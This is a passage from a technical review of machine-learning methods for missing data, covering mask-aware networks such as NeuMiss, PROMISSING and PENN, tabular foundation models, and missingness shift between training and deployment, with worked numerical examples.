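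When Ma and colleagues plotted the three-number codes, masks with X1 missing and masks with X1 observed formed separate clusters. The clusters overlapped more with 100 inputs than with 40, and the networks that separated the clusters better also predicted better.

*Pattern-Aware Graph Neural Networks for Handling Missing Data* (2026) compares a small network like f2 with three other ways to compress a mask. The first is a table with a learned code for each pattern in the training data, which has no entry for a new pattern. The second uses fixed random projections, which need no training. The third summarizes the mask by a few statistics, such as the share of inputs observed and the longest run of missing inputs.

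### When patterns fall into groups

PENN's theory assumes that the missingness patterns fall into K groups, with one best prediction function for each group:

f*(z, m) = f_k(z) for every mask m in group k.

The example with 50 inputs has 2^50 patterns but only two groups, because all that matters is whether X1 is missing. The running example with Y = X1 + X2 and zero filling also has two groups. Complete cases need z1 + z2, and all three incomplete patterns can use 1.8 · (z1 + z2).

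The number of groups depends on how many inputs affect the outcome and how they are related. In simulations where three of 20 inputs determined the outcome, there were eight groups. When two of those three were correlated with other inputs, there were 32, still far fewer than the roughly one million possible patterns. If most inputs matter, however, there may be nearly as many groups as patterns, and the assumption helps little.

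The error bound says how far PENN's expected squared error can be above that of the Bayes predictor. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it is

excess error ≲ Σ_k π_k · n_k^(−2β_k / (2β_k + t_k)) + cost of learning the groups + error from imperfect training.

Here π_k is the share of cases in group k, and n_k = n · π_k is the expected number of training cases in that group. β_k measures how smooth the group's function is, and t_k is roughly the number of inputs it depends on. The function is easier to learn when it is smoother and depends on fewer inputs.

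For example, if β_k = 2 and t_k = 1, the exponent is −0.8. With 10,000 cases in two equal groups, the sum is 5,000^(−0.8), or about 0.001. Fitting a separate model to each of 1,000 equally common patterns would leave only 10 cases per model, and the sum would be 0.16, more than a hundred times as large.

PENN has to learn the groups, but it usually learns about as fast as a method given the groups in advance. Ma and colleagues also prove that no method can have a better worst-case rate, apart from logarithmic factors. The result holds for every missingness mechanism, including MNAR, provided new cases follow the same mechanism as the training data.

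### What the mask added in tests

Ma and colleagues ran four simulations with 20 inputs and 10,000 training cases, two with MCAR gaps and two with MNAR gaps. They filled the gaps using mean filling, missForest and chained regressions. In all four simulations, and with every imputer, PENN had a lower error than a standard network without the mask, often much lower.

The standard network failed most badly with missForest under MNAR. In those simulations, each of two inputs was missing whenever it exceeded 0.4, so their missing values averaged 0.7 and their recorded values averaged −0.3. As in Le Morvan and Varoquaux's MNAR test, the filled values were probably too low but looked ordinary, which would explain why the network did so badly without the mask.

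In tests on real data with values removed artificially, PENN's advantage over the standard network depended on how the values were removed. The tests used 45,000 bank loans with 13 inputs each and 70,000 images of handwritten digits. With 30% of the loan inputs or half of each image missing completely at random, PENN did about as well as the standard network or better. It did significantly better when high interest rates were more likely to be missing, and when the chance of hiding each block of pixels depended on the digit.

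The digit test favors mask-aware models. Each block's chance of being visible was between 20% and 80% and depended on the digit, so the mask was a strong clue to the answer. The test confirms that PENN can use such a clue, but gives little evidence of how common such clues are.

Two datasets had naturally missing values. One contained 100,000 credit scores between 300 and 839, with values missing in 41 of its 304 inputs. The other covered 565,163 public contracts, with values missing in 14 of 25 inputs. Over ten random splits of each dataset, PENN explained clearly more of the variance than the standard network did.

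Ma and colleagues fitted the imputers to the training, validation and test rows together, the kind of leakage that Le Morvan and Varoquaux criticize. This probably affects the measured errors more than the comparison between the two networks, because both used the same filled data. A bigger limitation is that the standard network in these tests was not given the mask. The tests therefore show that the mask is useful, but only the example with the outcome 3 · X1² shows that compressing it works better than appending it.

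### A learned vector for a missing value

Transformers for tables convert each input into a vector, called an embedding, before relating the inputs to each other. They can use a learned vector for a missing input, so the developer doesn't need to fill in a number. SAINT, one of the models in Le Morvan and Varoquaux's benchmark, learns a separate missing-value vector for each input.

An appended indicator has a similar effect in an ordinary network. When the indicator is 1, it adds its own learned weights to the sums in the first layer. The main difference is that a transformer can keep the vectors of different inputs separate until later layers combine them.

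*MaskTab* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a single learned vector for all missing inputs. The network adds this vector to an embedding of the input's name, so a missing income and a missing age still have different representations. Learning a separate vector for each input raised the AUROC only from 0.7149 to 0.7194 on a private credit-risk dataset.

MaskTab also learns from records without known outcomes by hiding some of their values and predicting them. It uses one vector for values it hides and another for values that were already missing. The two vectors start out identical but can diverge during training, so the network can treat an informative gap differently from a random deletion. A separate pass trains the classifier on the original records, with no extra values hidden. Adding that pass raised the AUROC on the credit-risk data from 0.6976 to 0.7090.

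Zheng and colleagues compared the learned vector with four imputers on two public datasets. Home Credit concerns loan defaults and Sberbank concerns house prices.

| Treatment of missing values | Home Credit, AUROC (higher is better) | Sberbank, RMSE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.8625 | 0.2448 |
| Most common value | 0.8383 | 0.2419 |
| HyperImpute | Not reported | 0.2552 |
| ReMasker | 0.8609 | 0.2656 |
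| Learned vector | 0.8698 | 0.2345 |

The learned vector did best on both, and the two learned imputers did worse than zero filling wherever they had a result. But the gains are small: 0.007 in AUROC over zero filling and about 3% in RMSE over filling in the most common value. The comparison also didn't include imputed values combined with missing indicators, so the gain might come just from marking which values are missing.

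The study's largest improvement is harder to interpret because Zheng and colleagues introduced the learned vector and the value-restoring training in the same step. On the credit-risk data, the AUROC rose from 0.6472 with zero filling to 0.6976 with both changes.

### Gaps in a record over time

Hospital records also have gaps in time, because a monitor may record a patient's heart rate every few minutes while a laboratory tests their blood once a day. GRU-D, which Zhengping Che and colleagues published in 2018, was an influential early design for such data. It is a recurrent network, which reads a record one time step at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier steps.

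At each step GRU-D receives the mask and the time since each input was last observed. It fills a gap with a mixture of the last observed value and the training mean:

filled value = γ · last value + (1 − γ) · mean, with γ = exp(−max(0, w · δ + b)).

Here δ is the time since the last observation, and training sets w and b separately for each input. Suppose w is 0.1 per hour and b is 0, the mean heart rate is 80, and the last reading was 120. After 5 hours, γ is 0.61 and the filled value is 104. After 24 hours, γ is 0.09 and the filled value is 84. An input that changes slowly can have a smaller w, so its last value affects the filled value for longer.

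GRU-D applies a similar decay to its summary of the past. It also takes the mask as an input, so its predictions can depend on when tests were done and whether a doctor chose to repeat one.

### A simple baseline for graphs

Graph neural networks make predictions for linked items, such as articles that cite each other, by combining each item's inputs with those of its neighbors. Researchers have built many architectures for graphs with missing inputs. Some spread known values along the links, and others model the distribution of the missing values.

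Ferrini, Lachi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GNNs and Missing Features*, tested a much simpler method, GNNmim, which fills the gaps with zeros, appends the mask and runs an ordinary graph network. GNNmim was competitive with the special architectures across the datasets and missingness mechanisms they tested. It also did well on RelBench, a set of large benchmarks built from databases with naturally occurring gaps.

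Earlier comparisons were a poor test of how well methods handle missing inputs, because most of the input values were zero. In Cora, a standard dataset of 2,708 articles, each input records whether an article contains a certain word, and 98.7% of the entries are 0. Filling in a randomly missing entry with 0 is therefore nearly always correct. On such datasets, existing methods lost accuracy only after more than 90% of the entries had been removed.

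Ferrini and colleagues also bound the information about the outcome that random deletion can destroy. For inputs that are 0 or 1, each deleted entry costs at most

h(s) = −s · log₂ s − (1 − s) · log₂(1 − s)

bits on average, where s is the expected share of zeros. The maximum is 1 bit when half of the entries are zero, but at Cora's share it is only about 0.1. Ferrini and colleagues therefore added one synthetic and three real datasets with 5 to 15 inputs and few zeros, on which models that had looked robust failed.

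### Relying on the reason for a gap

As the Bordeaux example showed, a model that uses the mask as evidence depends on why values go missing. In the blood-test example, suppose a third of patients don't have the test and the model has no other inputs. It predicts a stay of 9 days for them, and the average stay over all patients is 7 days. If the laboratory closes and nobody has the test, the model predicts 9 days for everyone, although the average is still 7.

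An indicator that works only as a switch is safer. In the running example, 1.8 · x1 remains the best prediction when X2 is missing, no matter how often it is missing, as long as the gaps still occur by chance and the inputs keep the same distribution. In real data, one indicator may both act as a switch and carry information about the outcome, and its weights don't show how much of the gain comes from each. Van Ness and colleagues' selective method keeps the indicators most clearly linked to the outcome, so it can favor those whose meaning depends most on how people collected the data.

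## Networks that compute only with what was observed

An ordinary network that receives the mask as extra inputs must learn from data how to use it. Some architectures fix part of this use in advance by leaving missing inputs out of a matrix product, a weighted sum or an average. The most fully developed example is NeuMiss, which its designers derived from a formula for the best possible prediction.

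### One inverse matrix for every pattern

Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2020), in *NeuMiss networks*, started from a case in which they could write down the Bayes predictor exactly. The inputs are jointly normal, the gaps are MCAR or MAR, and the outcome is a linear function of the inputs plus noise, with intercept β_0 and weights β. The best prediction is then

β_0 + β_obs · x_obs + β_mis · [μ_mis + Σ_mis,obs · Σ_obs,obs⁻¹ · (x_obs − μ_obs)].

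The square brackets contain the conditional mean of the missing inputs, which the section on learned imputers explained.

The inverse, Σ_obs,obs⁻¹, is the hard part because each missingness pattern keeps different rows and columns of the covariance matrix Σ, and in general no simple rule converts one submatrix's inverse into another's. The classical approach estimates Σ with the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, then inverts the submatrix for each case's observed inputs. But this takes more computation as the number of patterns grows, and Le Morvan and colleagues could not run it with 50 or more inputs.

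### Approaching the inverse in steps

NeuMiss replaces the inversion with repeated multiplication and addition, which network layers can do. It starts from a rough guess S at the inverse and improves it with the rule

S_new = (I − Σ_obs) · S_old + I,

where Σ_obs is short for Σ_obs,obs and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If S_old is already the exact inverse, the rule returns it unchanged. Otherwise each step multiplies the remaining error by I − Σ_obs, which shrinks it as long as the eigenvalues of Σ lie between 0 and 1. Rescaling the inputs can always bring the largest eigenvalue below 1.

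Suppose two inputs each have variance 0.5 and their covariance is 0.25. Then I − Σ has 0.5 on the diagonal and −0.25 off it. Starting from S = I, the first step gives 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 on the diagonal and −0.25 off it. The second step gives 0.5 × 1.5 + (−0.25) × (−0.25) + 1 ≈ 1.81 on the diagonal. The last column of the table shows the same calculation when X2 is missing and Σ_obs is the single number 0.5.

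| Step | Both observed, diagonal | Both observed, off-diagonal | Only X1 observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.25 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.81 | −0.5 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 2.03 | −0.70 | 1.88 |
| Exact inverse | 2.67 | −1.33 | 2 |

After ten steps the diagonal reaches 2.58. The speed of convergence depends on ν, the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, which is 0.25 here. Le Morvan and colleagues proved that after ℓ steps the expected squared distance from the Bayes predictor is at most a constant times (1 − ν)^(2ℓ), so each step in this example multiplies the bound by 0.75², or about 0.56. When some inputs are nearly copies of others, ν is close to 0 and the bound shrinks much more slowly. Starting from a better matrix than the identity matrix also lowers the bound, and a network can learn one.

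### Multiplying by the mask

The network can apply the same steps directly to the observed values, after subtracting the means, without computing S. Each layer multiplies the current vector by I − Σ and adds the original centered values. Cases have different gaps, so each would need a differently trimmed matrix. Le Morvan and colleagues instead keep the full matrix and set the vector's missing entries to zero before and after each multiplication. In this report's coding, this means multiplying the vector by 1 − M, entry by entry.

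Suppose x1 is 1 above its mean and X2 is missing, so the vector starts as (1, 0). Multiplying by I − Σ gives (0.5, −0.25). The mask sets the second entry to 0, and adding the original vector gives (1.5, 0). The next layer gives (1.75, 0), and the first entry continues toward 2, as in the last column of the table. A final layer multiplies this entry by 0.25, the covariance between the two inputs. In the limit, this gives 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, which is how far the conditional mean of X2 lies above its overall mean.

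Without masking, the −0.25 would feed into the next layer, and the first entry would approach 2.67 instead of 2. A value of 2.67 would be correct if X2 had been observed at exactly its mean. Masking at every layer thus prevents the network from treating a filled value as an observed one, as happens with zero filling.

The multiplication by 1 − M is also the network's only non-linearity. For a given pattern of missing values, NeuMiss is a linear function of the observed values, as the Bayes predictor is in this setting. The mask determines which linear function the network applies.

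The same design can handle some MNAR gaps. Suppose an input is most likely to go missing when its value is near some center c, and the probability falls off on either side like a bell curve. The best fill is a weighted average of c and the ordinary conditional mean. In the running example, with x1 = 2, X2 has a conditional mean of 1.6 and a variance of 0.36. If c is 3 and the bell curve also has a variance of 0.36, the best fill is 2.3, halfway between 1.6 and 3. NeuMiss can approximate this fill by learning different values for μ and for the final layer's weights. The approximation is good when the missing inputs are nearly independent of each other given the observed ones.

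### Why d² can replace 2^d

Separate models for each pattern of missing inputs can't share what they learn, so each trains only on the rows with its own pattern. With 20 inputs, each missing independently half the time, any given pattern appears in about one row in a million. NeuMiss can learn how two inputs are related from every row where both are observed, which is a quarter of all rows in this example. Each of its layers is a d × d matrix, where d is the number of inputs, so 20 inputs need 400 weights per layer.

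The claim that NeuMiss needs on the order of d² training rows is based on this count and on simulations, in which the network worked well with more than about ten rows per weight. It overfitted slightly below that ratio, with 50 inputs and 20,000 rows, where a single layer has 2,500 weights and therefore eight rows per weight. An ordinary network with the mask appended did slightly better in that case.

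Le Morvan and colleagues' main experiments used normal inputs, a linear outcome and 50% of values missing. Under MCAR and MAR, EM was the most accurate method wherever it could run, as expected when its assumptions hold exactly. NeuMiss was the most accurate of the other methods in every case. With 10 inputs and 100,000 rows, its R² was less than 0.01 below the best achievable. When the gaps depended on the missing values themselves, NeuMiss clearly beat EM, chained imputation with linear regression, and the ordinary network with the mask. Its lead over the ordinary network grew with the amount of data. This held even for a mechanism that the theory doesn't cover, in which the chance of a gap rises or falls steadily with the value.

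Another simulation, with 20 inputs and 100,000 rows, tested whether the masking itself was responsible. Adding layers improved NeuMiss but not a ReLU network that received the zero-filled inputs and the mask. A ReLU network with a single hidden layer of d units did about as well as a one-layer NeuMiss. Le Morvan and colleagues proved that such a layer can imitate multiplication by the mask, up to a constant that the next layer can absorb. This helps explain why appending the mask often works well.

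The trained networks did not follow the iteration exactly. The 2020 version learned separate weights for each layer and did not add the original values back. It still needed far fewer layers than a network with weights set by the formula, and adding more than about five brought only small gains.

### Curved outcomes

NeuMiss alone can't represent an outcome such as X2². In their 2021 paper on imputation, Le Morvan and colleagues therefore used its layers as an imputer, placed an ordinary ReLU network after them and trained both parts together. Training to reduce prediction error then adjusts the filled values as well as the function that uses them. They also used the same matrix in every layer and added the input back each time, as in the original iteration, because both changes improved accuracy in their tests. Sharing the matrix also means that 20 layers have no more weights than one.

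They compared this joint network with other methods on three outcome functions (a bowl, a wave and one with an abrupt break), with strongly and weakly correlated inputs, and with MCAR and MNAR missing values. In all twelve settings, the joint network was the most accurate method apart from reference methods that used the true distribution of the data. Under MNAR, networks trained on data filled in by mean or chained imputation improved markedly when they also received the mask, which the joint network didn't need as a separate input. Boosted trees did poorly, possibly because they approximate smooth functions badly. The methods differed less in accuracy when the inputs were weakly correlated.

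Every simulation drew the inputs from a normal distribution, so these results show that the design works when its assumptions about the inputs are true. Real tables also contain categories, skewed amounts and outliers, which may be one reason why Van Ness and Udell found no advantage on real data for networks that learn to impute and predict together.

### Neutralizing a missing input

Kia, Mohammadian Rad and colleagues (2022), in *PROMISSING*, change only the first layer and don't estimate missing values at all. A first-layer unit computes a weighted sum of p inputs and adds a constant b, its bias. PROMISSING replaces missing input j with a "neutralizer" that depends on the unit's weight w_j for that input:

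u_j = −b / (p · w_j).

The product w_j · u_j is always −b/p, so each missing input removes its own term from the sum and one p-th of the bias. If q inputs are observed, the unit computes

(weighted sum of the observed inputs) + (q/p) · b.

For example, a unit with ten inputs and a bias of 0.5 uses a bias of 0.3 when four inputs are missing. It works like an ordinary unit when no inputs are missing and computes zero when all of them are.

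PROMISSING's formula is equivalent to filling missing inputs with zero and using a smaller bias, although Kia and colleagues emphasize that each unit has its own fill value for the same missing input. The bias depends on how many inputs are missing, not which ones, so the unit receives a count of the missing inputs instead of the full mask. The best predictor in the running example changes the weight on x1 when X2 is missing. PROMISSING therefore can't match it unless later layers make that change.

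The method is weakest when there are many inputs and most are missing. With 200 inputs and 190 blanks, only 5% of the bias remains and the sum has just ten terms. The unit's output is then close to zero, and the few observed values have little effect. A modified version, mPROMISSING, adds a learned weight w_c that counts more as more inputs go missing:

(weighted sum of the observed inputs) + (q · b + r · w_c) / p,

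where r is the number of missing inputs. The constant term now moves from b when nothing is missing to w_c when everything is. If the training data have few gaps, w_c has little to learn from, so Kia and colleagues advise creating artificial ones.

On public datasets with artificially removed values, PROMISSING and mPROMISSING did about as well as the better imputers, and boosted trees with built-in handling of missing values beat them all in every setting. Kia and colleagues also predicted whether 376 patients with psychosis would be in remission after four weeks of treatment. Only 17 patients had complete records. The AUROC was 0.67 for PROMISSING and 0.66 for both mPROMISSING and nearest-neighbor imputation, a difference within the margin of error. Dropping every incomplete input lowered the AUROC to 0.61.

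The methods differed more when Kia and colleagues removed groups of measurements from the 17 complete records, one group at a time. With imputation, the predicted probabilities kept changing with the measurements that remained. With mPROMISSING they moved toward 0.5, and with PROMISSING they ended slightly below it. The networks' predictions moved toward 0.5 because the training set had been balanced to contain equal numbers of both outcomes. Kia and colleagues interpret this shift as the network's way of saying "I do not know", but 67% of the patients went into remission, so the best estimate for a patient with no data is a 67% chance of remission.

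### Leaving an input out of attention

Transformers can leave out a missing input more directly. They represent each input as a vector, called a token, and update the tokens by attention. To update one token, the network gives every token j a relevance score s_j, converts the scores into weights and takes a weighted average. The weights are

a_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k).

A developer can exclude a missing input by deleting its token or by setting the token's attention score to minus infinity, which makes its weight exactly zero. For example, three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 have weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Without the second token, the other two have weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the developer had instead replaced the missing input with zero, the second token would still contribute to the average, with a weight that depends on the score computed from the filled value.

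The attention weights always add up to 1, so attention's output doesn't shrink as inputs go missing, and it needs no correction like Yi and colleagues' rescaling. But an average doesn't directly show how many tokens went into it, so it is harder for the network to use a gap as evidence than with the learned missing-value vectors described in the previous section.

### Dropped and blacked-out image patches

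Images provide a clear test of leaving out missing inputs. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when researchers hide part of an image to find out which parts a classifier relies on. Convolutional networks need an image without holes, so researchers have to fill the hidden region with black or another color. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each one into a token that also encodes its position, so Jain and colleagues could delete the tokens of the hidden patches. To process images with different numbers of remaining patches together, they added dummy tokens and excluded them from attention.

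They compared a convolutional network, ResNet-50, with a vision transformer of similar size on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. Neither had been trained with hidden patches. As more patches were blacked out, the convolutional network increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, apparently because the black squares served as evidence for objects with grid patterns. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least important patches were removed first, and by the time a quarter of the image was black, they were largely unrelated to the original predictions. The transformer, with the tokens for the missing patches deleted, usually kept its prediction or switched to a related class.

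The two models in this comparison differ in both their architecture and how patches are hidden. To separate these effects, Jain and colleagues also tested the transformer with blacked-out patches. It still did much better than the convolutional network on all their measures, so part of the benefit comes from the transformer itself. Deleting the tokens instead improved the results further.

Training with missing patches can also solve much of the problem. When Jain and colleagues retrained both networks with half of the patches hidden at random, the convolutional network became far more stable, while the transformer hardly changed. Deleting tokens is therefore most useful for a model trained only on complete images. Filling the hidden patches with the average color or random colors didn't help the original convolutional network. Blurring them helped somewhat, but a blurred patch still reveals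 some of its content.

Most of these measurements show whether a prediction stayed the same or related when part of the input was hidden, not whether it was correct. A good classifier should become less certain if the hidden part contains the decisive evidence. The gaps were also artificial, so their location gave no information about the class.

### Tables with blanks in pretraining

Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN are transformers pretrained on a huge number of tables, often artificial ones. Like TabImpute, they process a new table in one pass, but they predict outcomes instead of missing cells. If the pretraining tables have missing values, a model can learn to handle these before it processes any real data.

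In *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular*, Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues (2026) describe in detail how they create such gaps. Like Liang and colleagues, they generate each table from a random causal model and then delete cells from the inputs, so the outcome can still depend on the deleted values. About 21% of tables have gaps in the first stage of pretraining. This rises to about 27% in the two later stages, which add near-empty columns and gaps that depend on a shared score.

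| Kind of gap | Chance per table | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Structured | 20%, if there are no near-empty columns | The same rows in many or a few columns; a few columns for one class or one end of the outcome's range; cells in categorical columns; cells where that column or another has extreme values |
| Near-empty columns | 5% | 90–99% of the rows in 50–80% of the columns |
| Shared score | 3% | Certain columns, mostly in rows with a high score computed from other columns |
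| Independent | 1% | Each cell, with a probability of 1% to 8% |

Many of these gaps are informative. An instrument that can't report values outside its range produces MNAR gaps, and when doctors order a test only for a certain diagnosis, the gaps in its results are linked to the outcome. Most benchmarks use independent random gaps, which are the rarest kind.

It is unclear how much this variety improves predictions. Qu and colleagues tested the new tables together with learned embeddings for missing values, and the two changes brought only a marginal improvement in short training runs. The new tables also had other differences, such as noisier measurements and groups of correlated columns.

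### What current models do with a blank

The first version of TabPFN, the best-known model of this type, accepted only complete numerical tables, and the second added support for missing values. *TabPFN-3* (Prior Labs, May 2026) attaches an indicator of whether the value is missing to each cell before the network processes it. *TabPFN-3.5* (Prior Labs, September 2026) keeps the indicator and fills each blank with the column's mean over the rows with known outcomes. The network then receives the standardized value, its rank within the column and the indicator. Kumo Tabular similarly marks a filled value by adding a learned missing-value vector to its representation.

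These models accept tables with blanks, but they fill each blank with a value and mark it as missing rather than leave it out of the computation. This is the simple method from the previous section. The main difference is that the network no longer has to learn what the marks mean from a small table alone.

Models that take this approach can be very accurate. Qu and colleagues report that the largest Kumo Tabular model ranked first on all eight benchmarks, including TabArena, a collection of 51 real datasets. But these rankings depend on many properties of the data, so they don't show how well a model handles missing values.

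### Accuracy as cells disappear

*Tabular LLMs for Interpretable Few-Shot Alzheimer's Disease Prediction with Multimodal Biomedical Data* (2026) tested TAP-GPT, a language model adapted to small tables of patient data, by hiding 10% to 50% of the values at random in both the example patients and the patient to be diagnosed. TAP-GPT's accuracy fell gradually and stayed competitive with up to 40% of values hidden. At 50%, TabPFN matched it, while the other models had become much worse.

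*Data Language Models* (2026) covers more datasets and higher rates of missing data. It reports tests of Schema-1, run by the model's own developers, on 15 public classification datasets with up to 70% of the cells in the test rows removed completely at random. Schema-1 accepts missing values directly, and its average AUROC with 70% missing was higher than that of any other tested system with 50% missing. The average AUROC of XGBoost with mean imputation fell from 0.924 on complete rows to 0.642 with 70% missing.

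The drop for XGBoost probably overstates the advantage of a model that accepts blanks. The researchers removed cells only from the test rows, so XGBoost never trained on rows with the same gaps. As the running example showed, retraining on filled data can recover much of the loss from crude filling. The test is still relevant to a hospital that has complete research data but incomplete patient records.

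Results like these may not carry over to other foundation models. In Kumo Tabular's pretraining tables, at most about 8% of cells are missing independently at random, so a test that deletes half of the cells at random would be far outside that range. The tables also have much larger gaps, in the form of near-empty columns and missing blocks, but these follow a pattern that random deletion lacks.

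## When the pattern of missing inputs changes after training

The pattern of missing inputs can change after a model is trained, for example because a hospital changes its rules for ordering tests, a company redesigns a form, or a machine breaks down. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) defines a missingness shift as a change in the missingness mechanism while the distribution of the complete inputs and the outcome, P(X, Y), stays the same. In the hospital example, this means that different test results are missing from the records although the patient population hasn't changed.

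### A gap that no longer means good health

Suppose doctors test 500 of 1,000 patients for a disease and skip the rest because they see no need. The disease is present in 100 of the tested patients (20%) and 10 of the untested ones (2%). A mask-aware model trained on these records correctly predicts a 2% risk for a patient without a result.

The hospital then starts testing everyone, but a fault in the machine deletes some results at random. Patients without a result are now a random sample of all patients, so 11% of them are ill. The mask-aware model still predicts 2% for these patients. A missingness-unconditional prediction is correct at 11%, because it doesn't treat a missing result as evidence.

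Before the change, the unconditional prediction was wrong because it gave an 11% risk to patients whose risk was 2%. Each prediction is off by 0.09 in the setting it doesn't fit, which adds 0.09² = 0.0081 to the mean squared error for patients without a result. The practical consequences of the two errors may still differ. After the change, a hospital using the mask-aware model would expect 20 ill patients among every 1,000 without a result, but would have 110.

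Many shifts are partial. If doctors keep skipping the same 500 patients and the fault deletes 20% of the other 500 patients' results, then 600 patients have no result and 30 of them, or 5%, are ill. The mask-aware model's prediction of 2% is closer to this rate than the other prediction of 11%. The mask-aware model remains more accurate until the fault deletes a third of the results, when the true rate reaches 6.5%, halfway between the two predictions.

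Ignoring which inputs are missing isn't always the safer choice. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, trained models on patients admitted to intensive care on weekdays and tested them on weekend patients, whose tests followed a different pattern. Their recurrent network predicts survival, when staff will next order tests, and which of 21 laboratory tests they will run. It did better on weekend patients than models that ignored these decisions. But the weekend shift is probably mild, since doctors still order tests partly because a patient looks ill, while a machine fault would remove values regardless of the patient's condition.

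### When the best prediction stays the same

Zhou and colleagues prove that some shifts leave the best prediction unchanged. The model must receive the mask, and the gaps must either occur by chance or depend only on inputs that are always recorded. Then

P_before(Y | X_obs, M) = P_after(Y | X_obs, M).

Some kinds of cases become more common and others rarer, but the right prediction for each kind stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. In the running example with Y = X1 + X2, 1.8 · x1 therefore remains the best prediction when X2 is missing, however often that happens.

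The hospital example violates the condition because the doctors' reasons for skipping a test aren't in the record. If they decided by a symptom score that is always recorded, a missing result would add no information beyond the score. Even then, if they tested every patient with a high score, the training data would contain no high-score patient without a result, and the model would have to extrapolate when the machine lost such a patient's result.

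A model that is too simple can also fail under a harmless shift. With half of the X2 values missing and filled with zero, the best linear model in the running example was 1.59 · x1 + 0.53 · x2. If X2 is never missing later, this model has a mean squared error of 0.12, even though Y is exactly the sum of the two inputs. The model's coefficients are a compromise between complete and incomplete cases, and the shift changes which compromise is best.

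### When a missing value looks like a zero

Many records have no mask to show which values are missing. Zhou and colleagues worked with a healthcare provider whose records marked 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated. According to public figures, between 75.7% and 90.3% of adults in the region had received at least one dose. Many people had been vaccinated elsewhere, such as at a pharmacy, and their records looked the same as those of unvaccinated people. If the provider added a vaccination question to its intake form, the recorded rate would rise suddenly.

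Without a mask, the best prediction changes even if the gaps are completely random. In an example adapted from Zhou and colleagues, let X1 be standard normal, X2 = −3 · X1 plus noise, and Y = 3 · X1 + X2 plus noise, where both noise terms have variance 1. The direct effect of X1 on Y cancels its effect through X2, so Y has a variance of 2. A linear model trained on complete data learns the weights 3 and 1. If the records later show zero for every X1, the model predicts x2 alone, and its mean squared error is 10, compared with 2 for predicting the average for everyone. The best weight on x2 is now 0.1 instead of 1.

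Zhou and colleagues' remedy relies on a recorded "vaccinated" always being correct. If 40% of patients have this entry in the training data and 20% have it at a new hospital, the new hospital records it half as often. The developer can then delete half of these entries from the training data at random and retrain the model. This requires neither the true vaccination rate nor any outcomes from the new hospital, but the entries must go missing at random, and deletion works only if the new hospital has more gaps than the old one. For linear models, Zhou and colleagues also derive a formula that works whether the new hospital has more gaps or fewer, by rescaling the averages from which regression computes its weights.

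In a simulation with two identical inputs whose missing rates swapped after training, the unadjusted linear model had an error of 1.26 times the variance of the outcome. The formula reduced this to 0.19. Boosted trees, a more flexible model, reached 0.17 without the adjustment. They did need it in a second simulation, where the inputs conflicted.

The remedy failed on real hospital records. Zhou and colleagues trained linear models at each of two hospitals to predict death within 48 hours, then tested them at the other. The unadjusted models had AUROCs of 0.593 and 0.576. The formula lowered these to 0.540 and 0.556, and random deletion lowered them to 0.555 and 0.511. They point out that the hospitals probably also had different kinds of patients and that doctors may order tests according to a patient's condition, either of which would violate the assumptions.

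### Training the imputer together with the predictor

Most learned imputers try to restore the missing values. Salvador, Sequeira and Cardoso (2026), in *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?*, instead trained an imputer to help a classifier, and measured how it coped with a shift. Their method has four parts:

1. A standard imputer fills the gaps. The researchers choose it on validation data (cases held out of training) from mean, median, nearest-neighbor, missForest and TabImpute.
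2. An imputation network receives the observed values, the mask and this first fill, and computes a correction for each gap. The final value is the first fill plus a tenth of the correction.
3. A small classifier with 32 hidden units makes a prediction from the completed row.
4. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the classification error. It also hides some observed values on purpose. Smaller penalties apply if the network fails to restore these values or moves far from the first fill.

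The researchers deleted values from 36 complete public datasets so that the missing rate or mechanism differed between training and testing. In each case, they compared the joint method with whichever of the five standard imputers had the highest test accuracy. This standard is hard to beat because a developer couldn't know in advance which imputer would do best.

| Gaps in training | Gaps in testing | Average difference in accuracy | Share of comparisons won by the joint method |
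|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | −0.015 | 25% |
| 10% | 50% | +0.124 | 74% |
| 10% | 70% | +0.087 | 67% |
| 30% | 10% | −0.015 | 26% |
| 30% | 50% | +0.143 | 82% |
| 30% | 70% | +0.106 | 82% |
| MCAR | MAR | −0.013 | 24% |
| MCAR | MNAR | +0.178 | 80% |
| MAR | MCAR | −0.025 | 24% |
| MAR | MNAR | +0.154 | 78% |
| MNAR | MCAR | +0.135 | 80% |
| MNAR | MAR | −0.027 | 23% |

The joint method's gains are large and its losses are small. It does better when at least half of the test values are missing after training on fewer gaps, and when the test gaps are MNAR. It does worse whenever the test gaps are MAR. The two rows with MCAR test data are harder to explain, because the method does better after training on MNAR gaps but worse after training on MAR gaps. Salvador and colleagues suggest that MAR training may teach the model to rely on links between the gaps and the observed values, which are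 absent when values are deleted at random.

Joint training may not explain all of the joint method's gain on test data with more missing values. The method was also trained on rows with extra values hidden, and its imputation network received the mask. The classifiers it was compared with had neither advantage. Hiding extra values during training helps on its own and works with any imputer, so it could account for part of the gain.

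The benefit almost disappeared when the patterns of missing inputs were similar in training and testing. Across 98 datasets, the joint method kept 89.3% of the accuracy achieved on complete data, compared with 89.0% for filling in the mean. It beat its own initial fill in only 41.5% of cases and was on average 0.004 less accurate than that fill. It ranked first in the hardest of these settings, but its accuracy there wasn't significantly different from that of mean filling.

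Salvador and colleagues also built a version for incomplete training data and complete test data. It learns a separate correction for each missing training value. This version kept 96.4% of the complete-data accuracy, compared with 96.0% for nearest-neighbor imputation.

How accurately a method restored the missing values was again a poor guide to how well it predicted. The rank correlation between the two was 0.32 in the main method's tests and 0.16 in the other version's, where 1 would mean that the methods ranked the same on both. This agrees with the shallow slopes that Le Morvan and Varoquaux found for regression tasks.

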